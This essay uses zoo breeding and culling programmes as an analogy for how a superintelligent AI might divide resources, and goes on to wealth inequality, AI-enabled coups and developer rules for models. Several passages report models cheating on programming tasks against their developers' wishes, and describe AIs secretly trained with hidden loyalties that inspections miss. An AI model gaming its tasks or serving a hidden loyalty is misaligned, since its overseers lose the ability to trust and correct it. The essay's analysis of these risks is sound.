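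Meireles and colleagues want zoos to let animals breed, then either find homes for surplus animals outside the zoo system or kill them humanely. They suspect that individual zoos prevent births to avoid the bad publicity of a cull, and that the species suffers because so many zoos do this. All but one of the team work for zoos or are closely involved with zoos. Marcus Clauss, who led the team, said that culls would probably be unnecessary if he could keep building new enclosures, according to The Sunday Guardian's *Targeted killings needed to limit ageing zoo populations, study warns* (2026). But the team expects extra space to help only temporarily.

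### Which animals breed

Zoos rarely decide alone which of their animals should breed. For each managed species, a studbook records every animal's parentage, and a coordinator uses it to recommend pairings and transfers between zoos. Lincoln Park Zoo's *AZA Population Management Center* describes a team in the United States that works with more than 500 breeding programmes to draw up such plans.

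The main tool is mean kinship, which measures how closely an animal is related to the rest of the population. Jonathan Ballou and Robert Lacy proposed it for captive wildlife in 1994 and found that breeding based on it preserved genetic diversity better than random mating or simply avoiding inbreeding. Zoos around the world have since adopted it, according to *16 Years of breed management brings substantial improvement in population genetics*.

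The calculation starts with the kinship between two animals, f. *Management of diversity and inbreeding when importing new stock* defines this as the chance that two copies of a gene, one drawn at random from each animal, both descend from the same ancestral copy. For unrelated animals, f is 0. For full siblings with unrelated parents, it is 0.25. An animal's kinship with itself is 0.5, because half the time the two draws pick the same copy. The mean kinship of animal i in a population of N animals is then

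mkᵢ = (fᵢ₁ + fᵢ₂ + … + fᵢₙ) ÷ N

where the sum runs over the whole population, including animal i.

Suppose a population consists of five giraffes: three full brothers, plus a male and a female who have no relatives in the population.

- Each brother has a mean kinship of (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.2.
- The fourth male has a mean kinship of 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1.

The coordinator should therefore pick the fourth male to father the next calf. *Statistical analysis in support of maintaining a healthy traditional Siamese cat population* defines gene diversity as 1 minus the average mean kinship. Gene diversity here is 0.84. A calf by the fourth male would raise it to about 0.85, while a calf by one of the brothers would lower it to about 0.83.

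By the same arithmetic, gene diversity would fall to 0.78 if the fourth male died, but would rise slightly, to 0.844, if one of the brothers died, even if that brother was the healthiest giraffe of the five.

Mean kinship doesn't depend on rank, but it can work against high-ranking animals. A dominant male that has fathered half the herd has many relatives, so the coordinator will want other males to breed. Zoos therefore sometimes take an advantage away from the dominant animal, but they do it to preserve genes, not to be fair to the other males.

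### Marius

In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young male giraffe, with a bolt gun. Smith (2014) reports in *Giraffe Killing at Copenhagen Zoo Sparks Global Outrage* that Marius had just eaten rye bread, his favourite meal. Staff then butchered him in a three-hour demonstration for a crowd that included many children, and fed the meat to the lions.

Copenhagen Zoo gave two reasons for euthanizing Marius, a giraffe, in a statement quoted in MPR News' *Copenhagen Zoo euthanizes giraffe despite online protest* (2014). It said the European breeding programme already had plenty of giraffes with his genes, and the zoo's herd had no place for him. Zoos usually keep one adult male with a group of females, and according to International Business Times, Marius would probably soon have provoked dangerous fights with the older male.

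Copenhagen Zoo avoided giving its giraffes contraceptives because of the side effects, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Copenhagen Zoo kills healthy giraffe, sparking controversy*. Bengt Holst, the zoo's scientific director, said the most important thing was for animals to be healthy and have a good life, "whether this life is long or short".

Many critics objected that Marius had somewhere else to go. According to The Week's *Did Copenhagen Zoo have to kill Marius the giraffe?*, Yorkshire Wildlife Park in England had four male giraffes and room for a fifth, provided the keeper of the European studbook agreed. National Geographic (2014) reports that parks in Sweden and the Netherlands also offered to take him. A spokesman for Copenhagen Zoo said that members of the European zoo association don't own their animals and can't sell them to anyone who follows different rules. Those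 rules can't fully explain why Marius didn't go to Yorkshire, since the park had taken another giraffe from Copenhagen in 2012. By the logic of mean kinship, however, a spare place is better given to an animal with rarer genes.

In *RIP Marius*, PETA UK complains more broadly that zoos breed baby animals to attract paying visitors and then destroy them when they grow up and there is nowhere to put them. Holst saw surplus animals as a sign that the breeding programme was working. Both could be right, because a programme that needs a steady supply of young giraffes also gives visitors baby giraffes to look at.

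### The baboons at Nuremberg

On 29 July 2025, Nuremberg Zoo killed twelve healthy Guinea baboons. It had 43 in an enclosure meant for 25, and according to the zoo's *Baboon Population Management*, the crowding had led to more fights and bite injuries.

The zoo had been trying to control the group since 2011. In that time, only two other zoos had taken any of its baboons, 16 in all. Contraceptives that should have been temporary left females permanently infertile, so the zoo stopped using them in 2018. Sterilising males wouldn't have helped much, since one fertile male could mate with all the females. Nobody was running a project to release Guinea baboons into the wild. The zoo had extended the enclosure in 2009 and thought extending it again would only postpone the problem.

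Offers also came from four countries. The zoo says none of them worked out, in some cases because the people offering wouldn't describe the conditions the baboons would live in. A sanctuary in Wales never returned the zoo's questionnaire, and its director called the questions insulting.

Protesters didn't accept that the zoo had run out of options. On the day of the killing, seven activists climbed into the zoo and one glued her hands to the ground, PBS reports. *Outcry in Germany as zoo kills 12 baboons* (Shelton, 2025) reports that animal rights groups filed a criminal complaint against the management. German law forbids killing a vertebrate without reasonable cause. The zoo says the city departments involved agreed that it had one, but it accepts that the courts might have to decide.

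Critics could object, based on the zoo's own account, that it created the surplus itself. It could have kept using the contraceptives and let the group shrink, but then the group would have had few or no young. The zoo refused because wild Guinea baboons are in decline, zoos in the European association have only 278 of them, and it thinks mating and raising young are an important part of a baboon's life. These are serious reasons for keeping a breeding group, though they would not mean much to the twelve baboons.

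### Impartial but replaceable

Zoo staff and outside scientists spent months deciding which baboons to kill. They used decision trees that included the group's age structure and sex ratio, each animal's fitness, and whether a female was pregnant or nursing. The zoo doesn't list rank or being a keeper's favourite among the factors.

In one sense this was impartial, because if two females of the same age and condition had swapped places, their fates would have swapped too. But the zoo wanted to preserve a balanced breeding group, and any baboon of the right age, sex and condition could fill a place in it. The twelve were killed because there were too many baboons, whereas in 2011 Nuremberg had killed a male baboon because he kept taking unweaned babies from their mothers and holding on to them until they died.

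A parent can treat two children impartially and protect both, because neither child makes up for the loss of the other. A keeper can also be impartial by treating every animal as replaceable. So an AI with no favourites might protect each person, or it might protect a healthy human population without caring much who is in it. Nobody would be safe under the second kind of AI, even though it would give billionaires no advantage over anyone else.

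Zoos don't always treat animals as replaceable. The vet at Arnhem tried to save Luit, although the zoo had other male chimpanzees. Zoos also disagree about culling. The European zoo association, EAZA (2023), doesn't require its members to kill surplus animals, but it holds them responsible for any decision that damages the viability of the wider population. That rule is meant to protect the population, which may even benefit from an individual animal's death.

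### Do zoo animals live longer?

Zoos can occasionally kill animals and still give most of them long lives. In *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species and found that zoo animals lived longer in 84% of them. The benefit was greatest for species that breed fast and die young in the wild, presumably because zoos protect them from predators, disease and fights.

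They measured longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals alive at age one had died. This leaves out deaths in the first year, when zoos cull some young males, especially among ruminants. It also doesn't measure how good the animals' lives were. Every carnivore species in the comparison lived longer in zoos, yet carnivores are particularly prone to abnormal behaviour there.

Elephants used to be an exception. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared females in European zoos with wild African elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and with Asian elephants working in Myanmar's timber industry.

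| Female elephants | Median lifespan |
|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 years |
| African, Amboseli, natural deaths only | 56.0 years |
| African, Amboseli, including deaths caused by people | 35.9 years |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 years |
| Asian, born in captivity, Myanmar timber industry | 41.7 years |

A first pregnancy in an Asian elephant in a zoo had a 42% chance of producing a calf that survived its first year, compared with 83% in Myanmar. Moving an Asian elephant to another zoo also raised its risk of death for about four years. Transfers are one of the main alternatives to culling, so for some species this gentler policy may also harm animals. Clubb and colleagues suspected that stress and obesity explained much of the difference in survival.

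Newer evidence is more favourable to zoos. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL), which runs London Zoo, compared records of more than 3,000 elephants across two periods, 1960–1992 and 1992–2024. ZSL (2026) reports that life expectancy rose by up to 21% for females and up to 44% for males. Survival in the later period was about as good as in Amboseli, another Kenyan population and the Myanmar timber camps, and sometimes better.

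Chris Lewis of Born Free, which campaigns against keeping elephants in zoos, replies in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?* that the Kenyan figures include deaths caused by people. Such deaths took 20 years off the median lifespan in the older Amboseli figures. Lewis adds that infant survival in zoos was still lower for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes. So zoos have improved, but their elephants do well mainly by comparison with elephants that people kill or put to work.

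Zoo animals can even live longer while ageing faster. In *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, the median survival age was about 21 years for zoo penguins and 13.5 for wild ones, but chemical marks on the zoo penguins' DNA suggested that their bodies were ageing faster. They apparently lived longer because they were safe from predators and starvation, despite being in worse shape for their age. People under a protective AI might likewise live much longer without living better. Survival figures also don't measure what animals lose by having no say in where they live or whether they breed.

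### Universe 25

In 1968, John Calhoun of the US National Institute of Mental Health put four pairs of mice into an enclosure he called Universe 25. He tried to remove every usual cause of death except old age. The enclosure had no predators and a mild temperature, and he chose mice from a colony with strict disease controls.

In *Death Squared*, Calhoun describes a square pen 2.57 metres across, with walls the mice couldn't climb. It had 256 nest boxes, each with room for fifteen mice. He calculated that the pen had enough shelter for 3,840 mice, water for 6,144 and food for 9,500.

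After the first births, the population doubled about every 55 days and reached 620 by day 315. The doubling time then rose to about 145 days, and the population peaked at roughly 2,200 around day 560. No mouse born after day 600 survived to weaning. In June 1972 there were 122 mice left, all too old to breed, and according to Distillations the last had died by spring 1973.

Even when the mouse population was growing fastest and had food and shelter for thousands more, the most successful of the 14 breeding groups produced 111 young, while the least successful produced 13. The most dominant male lived with the most successful group.

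Calhoun thought the collapse began when too many young mice survived. In the wild, those that failed to win a territory would have left, but in the enclosure they had to stay. Rejected males gathered in the middle of the floor and barely moved, except when one attacked the others. Males with territories wore themselves out defending them. Nursing females took over the fighting, and some attacked their own young. Many mice born later never learned to court or raise a family. Calhoun called the males among them "the beautiful ones" because they spent their time eating, sleeping and grooming and had no scars.

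The mice had room to spare at the population's peak, when a fifth of the nest boxes were usually empty. Mice that Calhoun's colleague Halsey Marsden later moved to uncrowded pens still hardly bred. Calhoun blamed a shortage of social roles, not nest boxes, and saw "no logical reason" why something similar shouldn't drive humans to extinction.

That is a weak argument, since many logically possible things are very unlikely. Gwern, in *Mouse Utopia*, is sceptical of Calhoun's experiments and describes how they became a stock example in debates about overpopulation, riots and crime. Universe 25 was a single colony, founded by eight mice from one laboratory strain. People can also respond to a shortage of roles in ways that mice can't, such as starting a new choir or moving to another town.

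Other evidence on crowding is less alarming. In 1975, researchers found no significant relationship between population density in New York and measures such as birth rates and mental-hospital admissions. *Effects of Varied Housing Density on a Hybrid Mouse Strain* reports that among mice kept three to twelve to a cage for up to 20 months, mortality didn't depend on the number in each cage. The mouse study is only a limited test of Calhoun's idea, because small caged groups don't have to form a society of thousands. Universe 25 shows at most that unlimited food doesn't guarantee a healthy society, at least among mice that can't leave.

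### How long sunlight would last

For people, the simplest problem with numbers is arithmetic. The sunlight that reaches Earth comes to about 21 million watts for each of today's 8.3 billion people. If the population grew by 1% a year for 1,000 years, it would multiply by

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

Each person's share would then be about 1,000 watts, less than half of what the average person uses today. There would be about 174 trillion people, with less than a square metre of land each.

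This isn't a forecast, since the world's population is growing by slightly less than 1% a year and the rate is falling. But superintelligence could push the rate up again. If nobody died and people kept having children at today's rate, about 130 million births a year, the population would grow by about 1.6% a year, and each person's share would fall to 1,000 watts in about 630 years. Zoos have the same problem with old animals on a smaller scale. Uploads could presumably copy themselves, and a population that doubled every year would reach that point in less than 15 years, though uploads might also need less energy.

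Moving into space would help for a while, but at 1% annual population growth, even the Sun's whole output would be enough for only about another 2,200 years. Reaching other stars would add time but couldn't keep up with steady growth. Even if people spread out in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they had reached would be growing by only 1% a year after 300 years, and by 0.1% a year after 3,000. Abundance can therefore last only if population growth eventually slows to almost zero.

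People might slow population growth voluntarily by having fewer children, as families in rich countries already have. But a small group can undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose 99.9% of people keep their numbers constant, while the other 0.1% grow by 2% a year. The second group starts with 8.3 million people and catches up with the first in about 350 years. This assumes that children keep their parents' habits. Many wouldn't, but over thousands of years a few who did would be enough.

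The alternative is to impose a limit. An AI that promised everyone a generous share of energy would have a reason to control the population, as a zoo does. It could do so without killing anyone or choosing the parents, by allowing every person the same number of children. That would be more impartial than a breeding programme but still a very intrusive use of power.

It could also give each person alive today a fixed share and let them divide it among their descendants. Large families would then reduce their own descendants' shares instead of everyone's, so nobody would need permission to have a child. But an only child would inherit ten times as much as each child in a family of ten, and after a few generations people would again be rich or poor because of who their ancestors were.

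## How powerful people could keep their advantage

Even if everyone alive received the same share of the world's wealth, their descendants would end up with unequal wealth. In practice, people would enter the age of superintelligence with very unequal shares, and those who were ahead might stay ahead by continuing to own most of the machines, commanding the AI themselves, or controlling a state that commands it. In the zookeeper comparison, any of these would make those people the owners of the zoo.

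### Equal returns and frozen shares

People who start with nothing usually get ahead by working or founding a business. Rudolf Laine argues that if AI did all such work better and more cheaply than people, their only income would come from what they own or are given. In Alexander's restatement of the argument in Astral Codex Ten, everyone would also have an equally good AI managing their investments, so everyone would earn about the same return.

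Write w for a person's wealth, r for the yearly return and s for the fraction of the return that the person saves. Next year's wealth is then

w × (1 + s × r)

If everyone earns the same rate of return r and saves the same share s of it, all fortunes grow by the same factor and nobody's share of the total changes. Suppose Ann has $9 million and Ben has $1 million, and both earn 50% a year and save four-fifths of it. Each fortune grows by 40% a year, so after 20 years Ann has about $7.5 billion and Ben has about $840 million. Ben is very rich by today's standards, but Ann still owns 90% of their combined wealth.

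Shares stay fixed only if people save the same fraction of their returns, and the rich can more easily afford to save. If Ann saves 90% of her return and Ben saves 60%, her fortune grows by 45% a year and his by 30%. After 20 years Ben has $190 million, but his share has fallen from 10% to about 1.2%. His share keeps falling as long as they save at these rates.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect something like this in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. According to a reply, *Dos Capital*, they assume that AI and robots can replace all human labour, returns on capital are high, large investors get better opportunities than small ones, and governments redistribute little. Under these assumptions, inequality grows without limit, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, approaches 1. The largest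 shares go to whoever invests with the longest view.

Inheritance would tend to break up large fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. But Alexander doubts this would matter much, since some plutocrats would keep their fortunes whole.

He also points out that the most visible inequality might not involve billionaires. If everyone received $50,000 a year from the state and investments returned a thousandfold in the first year, someone who invested half the payment would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next $50,000. If people stop dying of old age, those born before superintelligence could have earned such returns for centuries by the time young people receive their first payment.

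A modest wealth tax could gradually even out shares of wealth that would otherwise stay fixed. Suppose a government takes 2% of everyone's wealth each year and pays the money back in equal amounts, which people invest. If Ann and Ben earn and save at the same rates, the gap between Ann's share and an equal share shrinks by 2% a year, however fast the economy grows. Her share falls from 90% to 70% in about 34 years and to 55% in a century. But if she saves 90% and he saves 60%, the 2% tax only holds her share at about 91%. A 10% tax would bring it down to about 70%.

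The finding that the distribution of wealth stays frozen is rather sensitive to its assumptions. If some people always save more than others, ownership tends towards a single person, but even a small permanent tax can prevent this. The outcome depends on whether anyone can still impose that tax.

A company could also limit its owners' claims in advance. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and any further profit went to its nonprofit arm. If a stake had grown a millionfold, the investors would have kept 0.01% of it and the nonprofit would have received the rest. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

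### What money could buy

Laine thinks wealth would bring more power than it does now, because talent is currently hard to buy. His example is Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos founded two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX became far more successful. A rich person has to find, recognise and persuade the best engineers, who often care more about a mission than a salary.

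AI removes most of these obstacles. A company can run as many copies of its best AI researcher as its chips allow, and the copies don't turn down work to wait for a more inspiring project. An investor who now needs a founder with an idea could have AIs start hundreds of companies instead. Unusually talented poor people would lose the main way they have overtaken rich people of ordinary ability.

Laine expects politics to change less than most careers, since voters will probably want human politicians. A seat in parliament might become one of the few positions a person could still win without owning much. That would make political office more valuable, the opposite of the prediction in step three.

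### Who would enforce a title deed?

Owning a share of the world is only useful if somebody stops others from taking it. Property rights are entries in registers, and states back them with force. Sceptics doubt that a superintelligence strong enough to overpower every state would respect those registers. They cite the Aztecs, who were rich but lost their gold to the better-armed Spanish. The AI might not even need to break the law, since it could persuade people to sign their property away.

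A world with many AIs isn't obviously safer for people who own property. The AIs might respect each other's property, as countries respect each other's borders, because fighting would damage both sides. But people would have little to offer in such an agreement, so the AIs might ignore human property claims, as human courts ignore the territory that dogs mark.

This objection works well against Trammell and Patel, since *Dos Capital* finds that they tacitly assume property claims will hold forever and at any scale. It doesn't work if the AI does what its makers want, a possibility Alexander defends. He expects companies to keep training AIs roughly as they do now, to serve users well, obey the law and defer to some board, which governments would later join. He doubts there will be time to replace these instructions, which suit a good remote worker, before superintelligence arrives. An AI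 that obeys the law also enforces property rights. The people in charge would mostly be rich, and so unlikely to want to abolish money.

States could also seize the property themselves. Laine doubts this because *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, finds that large reductions have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from a deliberate political choice. But people have had reasons to accept inequality that superintelligence would remove. Many believe that wealth rewards hard work, or hope to be rich one day. Neither would make much sense if nobody worked and each person's share of wealth never changed. That makes high taxes on wealth more likely than history alone implies, provided voters still decide.

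Even if today's rich lost everything, the result might not be equality. The senators of the western Roman Empire turned many free farmers into tenants whom the law tied to the land. By the eighth century, the senators had disappeared as a ruling class and power had passed to military leaders, many of them descended from the Germanic soldiers Rome had relied on for its defence. The tenants stayed on the land under these new masters.

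The same could happen to shareholders. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a committee of officials and business leaders ends up overseeing the superintelligence. Some readers took this committee to be a new ruling class that had replaced the shareholders. Alexander replied that some of its members might be the largest shareholders, and that it could keep money for the same reasons governments keep it now. Either way, a few people would be in charge. Step four needs more than the fall of the present elite, because an AI can take one group's advantage and give it to another.

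### Taking command of the AI

Someone who commanded a superintelligence wouldn't need to legally own much to keep their advantage. For example, a chief executive who had secretly trained the company's AI to be loyal to him would probably have little reason to leave if the board voted to dismiss him.

Alexander thinks the secret training would be very hard to carry out, and he compares the executive to a hospital boss who wants the staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes. The executive would have to get rid of the company's alignment researchers without anyone asking why. Their replacements would need to be loyal and extremely competent, since a mistake could destroy the world. They would have to spend months changing every important model without any colleague noticing or telling the government. The company would also need a big enough lead that all its rivals and the world's governments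 together couldn't stop it. If the executive began too early, he would have to keep the conspiracy going for years, but if he waited, the government might be watching him as closely as it watches foreign powers.

Alexander's critics reply that people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. Stalin rose by putting loyal people in key positions, and an executive who already chooses the staff could do the same. Colleagues might go along with a series of small changes if each had an innocent explanation. Alexander answers that many people did warn about Stalin, but Stalin could have them killed. AI researchers who distrust their boss can quit, criticise him in public and found a competitor, and several groups at OpenAI have done so.

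I doesn't take a rogue executive, though.

A whole company could train its AI to put the company's interests above everyone else's, and most of the people in a position to object would then benefit from keeping quiet. The obstacles Alexander describes are mainly colleagues who would refuse to help one man betray them, so these obstacles give much less protection to people outside the company.

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, argued that AIs able to fight and govern would remove an obstacle to seizing power. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. The AIs might be openly loyal to a head of state or a company's leader, or they might have a hidden loyalty that no inspection detects. Or a small group might be the only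 people with access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan and carry out the coup.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies have written rules against some of this. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with one, even if Anthropic itself asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

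OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. It rules out using the company's models for "mass surveillance" and forbids them from pursuing their own goals, such as "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". It also tells them not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by whistleblowing. A model that followed all this could decline to help with a coup but wouldn't report it. That restriction is reasonable, because few people want a chatbot that calls the police on a hunch. But it means a refusal protects the public only if the plotters can't find another model to do the work.

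A written rule is also weak evidence of what a model will do. Developers train models on examples of good and bad responses, most of them to fairly ordinary requests. Models have still cheated on programming tasks, against their developers' wishes. One explanation is that training sometimes rewarded the cheating, so the models learned to follow the rules except on programming tasks. If so, better training might fix the problem. A more pessimistic explanation is that the models never internalized the rules and will ignore them in any situation unlike their training, such as a request to help overthrow a government.

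Even a model that followed its rules perfectly would be only as safe as the process for changing those rules. The company that wrote them can rewrite them, and it could train a private version of the model to follow different rules.

Governments can press for changes too. According to the Astral Codex Ten podcast, Anthropic signed a contract in 2025 that required the Pentagon to follow the company's usual usage policy. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace the policy with permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted a guarantee that nobody would use its AIs for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision, and the Pentagon refused. The dispute was about whether a company or a state should have final authority over what an AI will refuse to do.

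Alexander would generally rather have AI obey the state than a company, as long as the state is a democracy. He suggests in Astral Codex Ten that the White House could ask companies to change their AIs' instructions from "in cases of conflict, listen to your parent company" to "listen to the US government". This would be easy now and might matter enormously later, but it would protect ordinary people only while they could still vote the government out.

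### Rulers who need nobody

Since the industrial revolution, rulers have had selfish reasons to treat people fairly well. A strong country needed skilled workers, willing soldiers and customers with money to spend. Laine and his co-author Luke Drago worry that AI will remove these reasons, a problem they call the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, in which some governments with large oil revenues neglect their people because they don't depend on their taxes.

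A ruler who cares only about revenue will pay for schools that cost $100 million a year if the skilled work they make possible brings in $150 million in taxes. Once machines do that work, the schools bring in nothing, and the ruler can save $100 million a year by closing them. The pupils also lose their means of protest, because a strike has no effect when nobody needs the strikers' work, and an army of machines won't defect to the protesters.

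Laine thinks people might still be better off than medieval peasants, because lords gained by exploiting peasants and these rulers would gain nothing by exploiting anybody. They would neglect people instead, which could still kill those who had no land or income of their own.

Competition between states could make generosity harder. Suppose two countries could each double their output every year by reinvesting all of it. If one gives its people a tenth of its output, it grows by 90% instead, and after ten years its rival is about 1.7 times as large. In a starker example from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, America has a ninefold lead and could easily crush its rival.

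But a country that gave its people 1% of its output would fall only about 5% behind in ten years. Once 1% of output is enough to support everybody, doing so would put the country at little disadvantage.

Rulers might also share for reasons other than revenue. Some would care about their people, and some would inherit laws and habits that were hard to drop. Norway shares its oil money widely, and it was a democracy long before it found oil. Laine's best case is a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway. He notes that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies, while 27% live in closed autocracies, where rulers would inherit fewer such habits.

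Another reason, which Alexander imagines, is that plutocrats who each rule a planet might compete for subjects by offering them a better life. This would work only if the rulers wanted subjects and the subjects could afford to leave. His *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes capture by oligarchs as "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of plenty.

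In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are optimistic about democracy. They argue that people who worry about the far future underestimate the institutions that got liberal societies past earlier predicted crises, and that democratically governed markets are still the best way to handle transformative AI and the settlement of space. Those institutions do have a real record of success, but they built it while governments needed their citizens' labour, so we can't infer from it how well they would work if governments didn't.

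Laine concludes that people should secure guarantees while they still have bargaining power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* has a slightly different priority, which is to keep options open. It recommends preventing autocracy after AI matches human abilities, putting off decisions about who governs space, and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. The two aims can conflict, because nobody can correct an irrevocable guarantee if it turns out to be a mistake.

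### Selling the galaxies

A 2026 dispute concerned whether inequality could return even after an equal start. It began with *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to monitor each other's data centres, pause AI at about the level of top human experts, and build superintelligence only in 2040. Every citizen receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The epilogue and a supplement discuss how to divide up space.

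Even this plan needs the approval of people who would lose power under it. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that the agreement would make the average Chinese citizen much richer but would reduce the power of the Chinese leaders who have to sign it. Another replied that without the agreement, those leaders would lose the race to the United States and could lose their power altogether.

The main criticism of the epilogue is *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*. It accepts that Plan A would be a far better future than most. Under the plan, people receive claims on space and may sell them for assets on Earth. The criticism objects that this lets people who were already rich buy other people's galaxies and keep them permanently.

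Russia after the Soviet Union is a precedent. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had gained control. People sold because they needed money soon and had little idea what the shares would be worth.

A reader of the scenario doubts that this would happen with galaxies, because there wouldn't be enough money on Earth to buy them. Today's figures support the doubt. The world's billionaires have $19.7 trillion in total, or less than $2,400 for each of 8.3 billion claims. If nobody would sell for under $10,000, the billionaires could buy less than a quarter of the claims. Someone with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would be unlikely to sell a galaxy for $10,000, although billionaires would presumably be richer by then too.

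But the sales could happen gradually. Suppose 1% of the remaining small owners sell their claims each decade, and the buyers never sell anything back. After 1,000 years, about 63% of the claims would have been sold. People who live for a very long time have many chances to make one bad decision, and those who sell a permanent claim have no way to get it back.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* therefore proposes making the claims untradable. Nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. The law already treats some things this way. People can't sell their organs in most countries, sign away their Social Security benefits in the United States, or sell themselves into slavery. The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests only a waiting period before people can sell, and describes even that as somewhat paternalistic.

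A ban on selling claims to space resources would stop some trades that leave both sides better off. Someone who wants a quiet life on Earth may prefer a house by the sea to a galaxy. The owner could instead keep the claim and have machines send home whatever is worth sending, which might work for nearby stars but not for a galaxy millions of light years away. The ban makes most sense if a claim determines how long its owner can live, since most people would regret having sold it.

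A second proposal is to leave most of space unallocated. People would divide up everything within 1,000 light years now, and later generations would decide who gets each further shell, 1,000 light years thick. If stars were evenly spread, the first allocation would cover only a thousandth of what lies within 10,000 light years, so an early mistake would affect very little. One commenter worries that people would copy themselves to get more space in later rounds. The law could count all the copies as one person, but lawmakers would then have to decide when a copy, or a carefully indoctrinated child, becomes a separate person.

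All these schemes need someone to enforce them across enormous distances. If one galaxy invaded another, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years. The *AI 2040* supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star should carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that stops colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea by having each nightwatchman stay stronger than anyone in its colony and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Forethought warns that this could lock in bad rules and that a flaw shared by all the copies could be disastrous, and it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

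A nightwatchman AI would protect human property, which some sceptics think no AI would do. It would protect an owner of a thousand galaxies exactly as carefully as an owner of one, so the same people would keep their advantage even though the AI favoured no one. The fairness of the result would depend entirely on the shares it was told to protect.

An *AI 2040* co-author was asked why the scenario didn't let superintelligent advisers work out the ideal arrangement, and he largely agreed that it should. He said the group had described auctions and claims to make the future concrete, but that in practice people should mostly hand such questions over to the AIs by then. He added that making AIs good enough at philosophy for this might be very difficult and might not happen by default.

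## What impartial allocation would mean

Even if people leave the division of resources to an impartial superintelligent AI that takes no orders from anyone who stands to gain, its impartiality doesn't determine how much each person gets. Several rules ignore who people are and how powerful they used to be, and a person's share can be twice as large under one as under another.

### Dividing 100 units

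Ann and Ben have 100 units of energy to share. With x units, Ann's welfare is √x and Ben's is √(2x). The square roots mean that each extra unit does less good than the one before. The 2 means that one unit does as much for Ben as two do for Ann, perhaps because she has an illness that makes everything take more effort. Before the AI took over, Ann owned 90 of the units and Ben owned 10.

| Rule | Ann's units | Ben's units | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare |
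|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| Greatest total welfare | 33 | 67 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Priority to the worse off | 67 | 33 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| Bargaining from zero | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| Existing claims | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 14.0 |

Equal division gets complicated when there are many different goods. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people who each get the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on their island, until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. With only one good, this comes to 50 units each. Ben ends up with more welfare than Ann. Dworkin would accept this gap if it came from Ann's expensive tastes, but if it came from an illness, he would want some kind of insurance to compensate her.

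Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), judged actions by how much they add to total happiness. John Stuart Mill later attributed to him the impartial-sounding slogan "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". If Ann and Ben start with 50 units each, moving one unit from Ann to Ben would raise his welfare by about 0.10 and reduce hers by only 0.07, so an AI that maximizes total welfare moves it. The AI stops when Ann has 33 units and Ben has 67, because the next unit would do equal good for either of them. Ann has lost a third of her equal share, and total welfare has risen by about 1.5%. The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that a rule like this gives less to a disabled person because the disability makes it harder to turn income into welfare.

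John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who are worst off. Economists usually apply this idea to welfare. Ann is worse off at 50 units each, so the AI gives her more until she and Ben both have a welfare of 8.2. Beyond that point Ben would be the worse off. (Rawls himself compared people by their income, rights and other all-purpose goods, not by their welfare. If the units are what count and there are always 100 of them, his rule gives 50 each.)

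Derek Parfit argued for a milder kind of priority in a 1991 lecture, in which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but not infinitely more. For example, an AI that maximized the sum of the square roots of people's welfare would give Ann 44 units and Ben 56. Stronger priority would move the division towards 67 for Ann and 33 for Ben. So an AI that had settled on helping the worse off would still have to decide how much extra weight to give their welfare.

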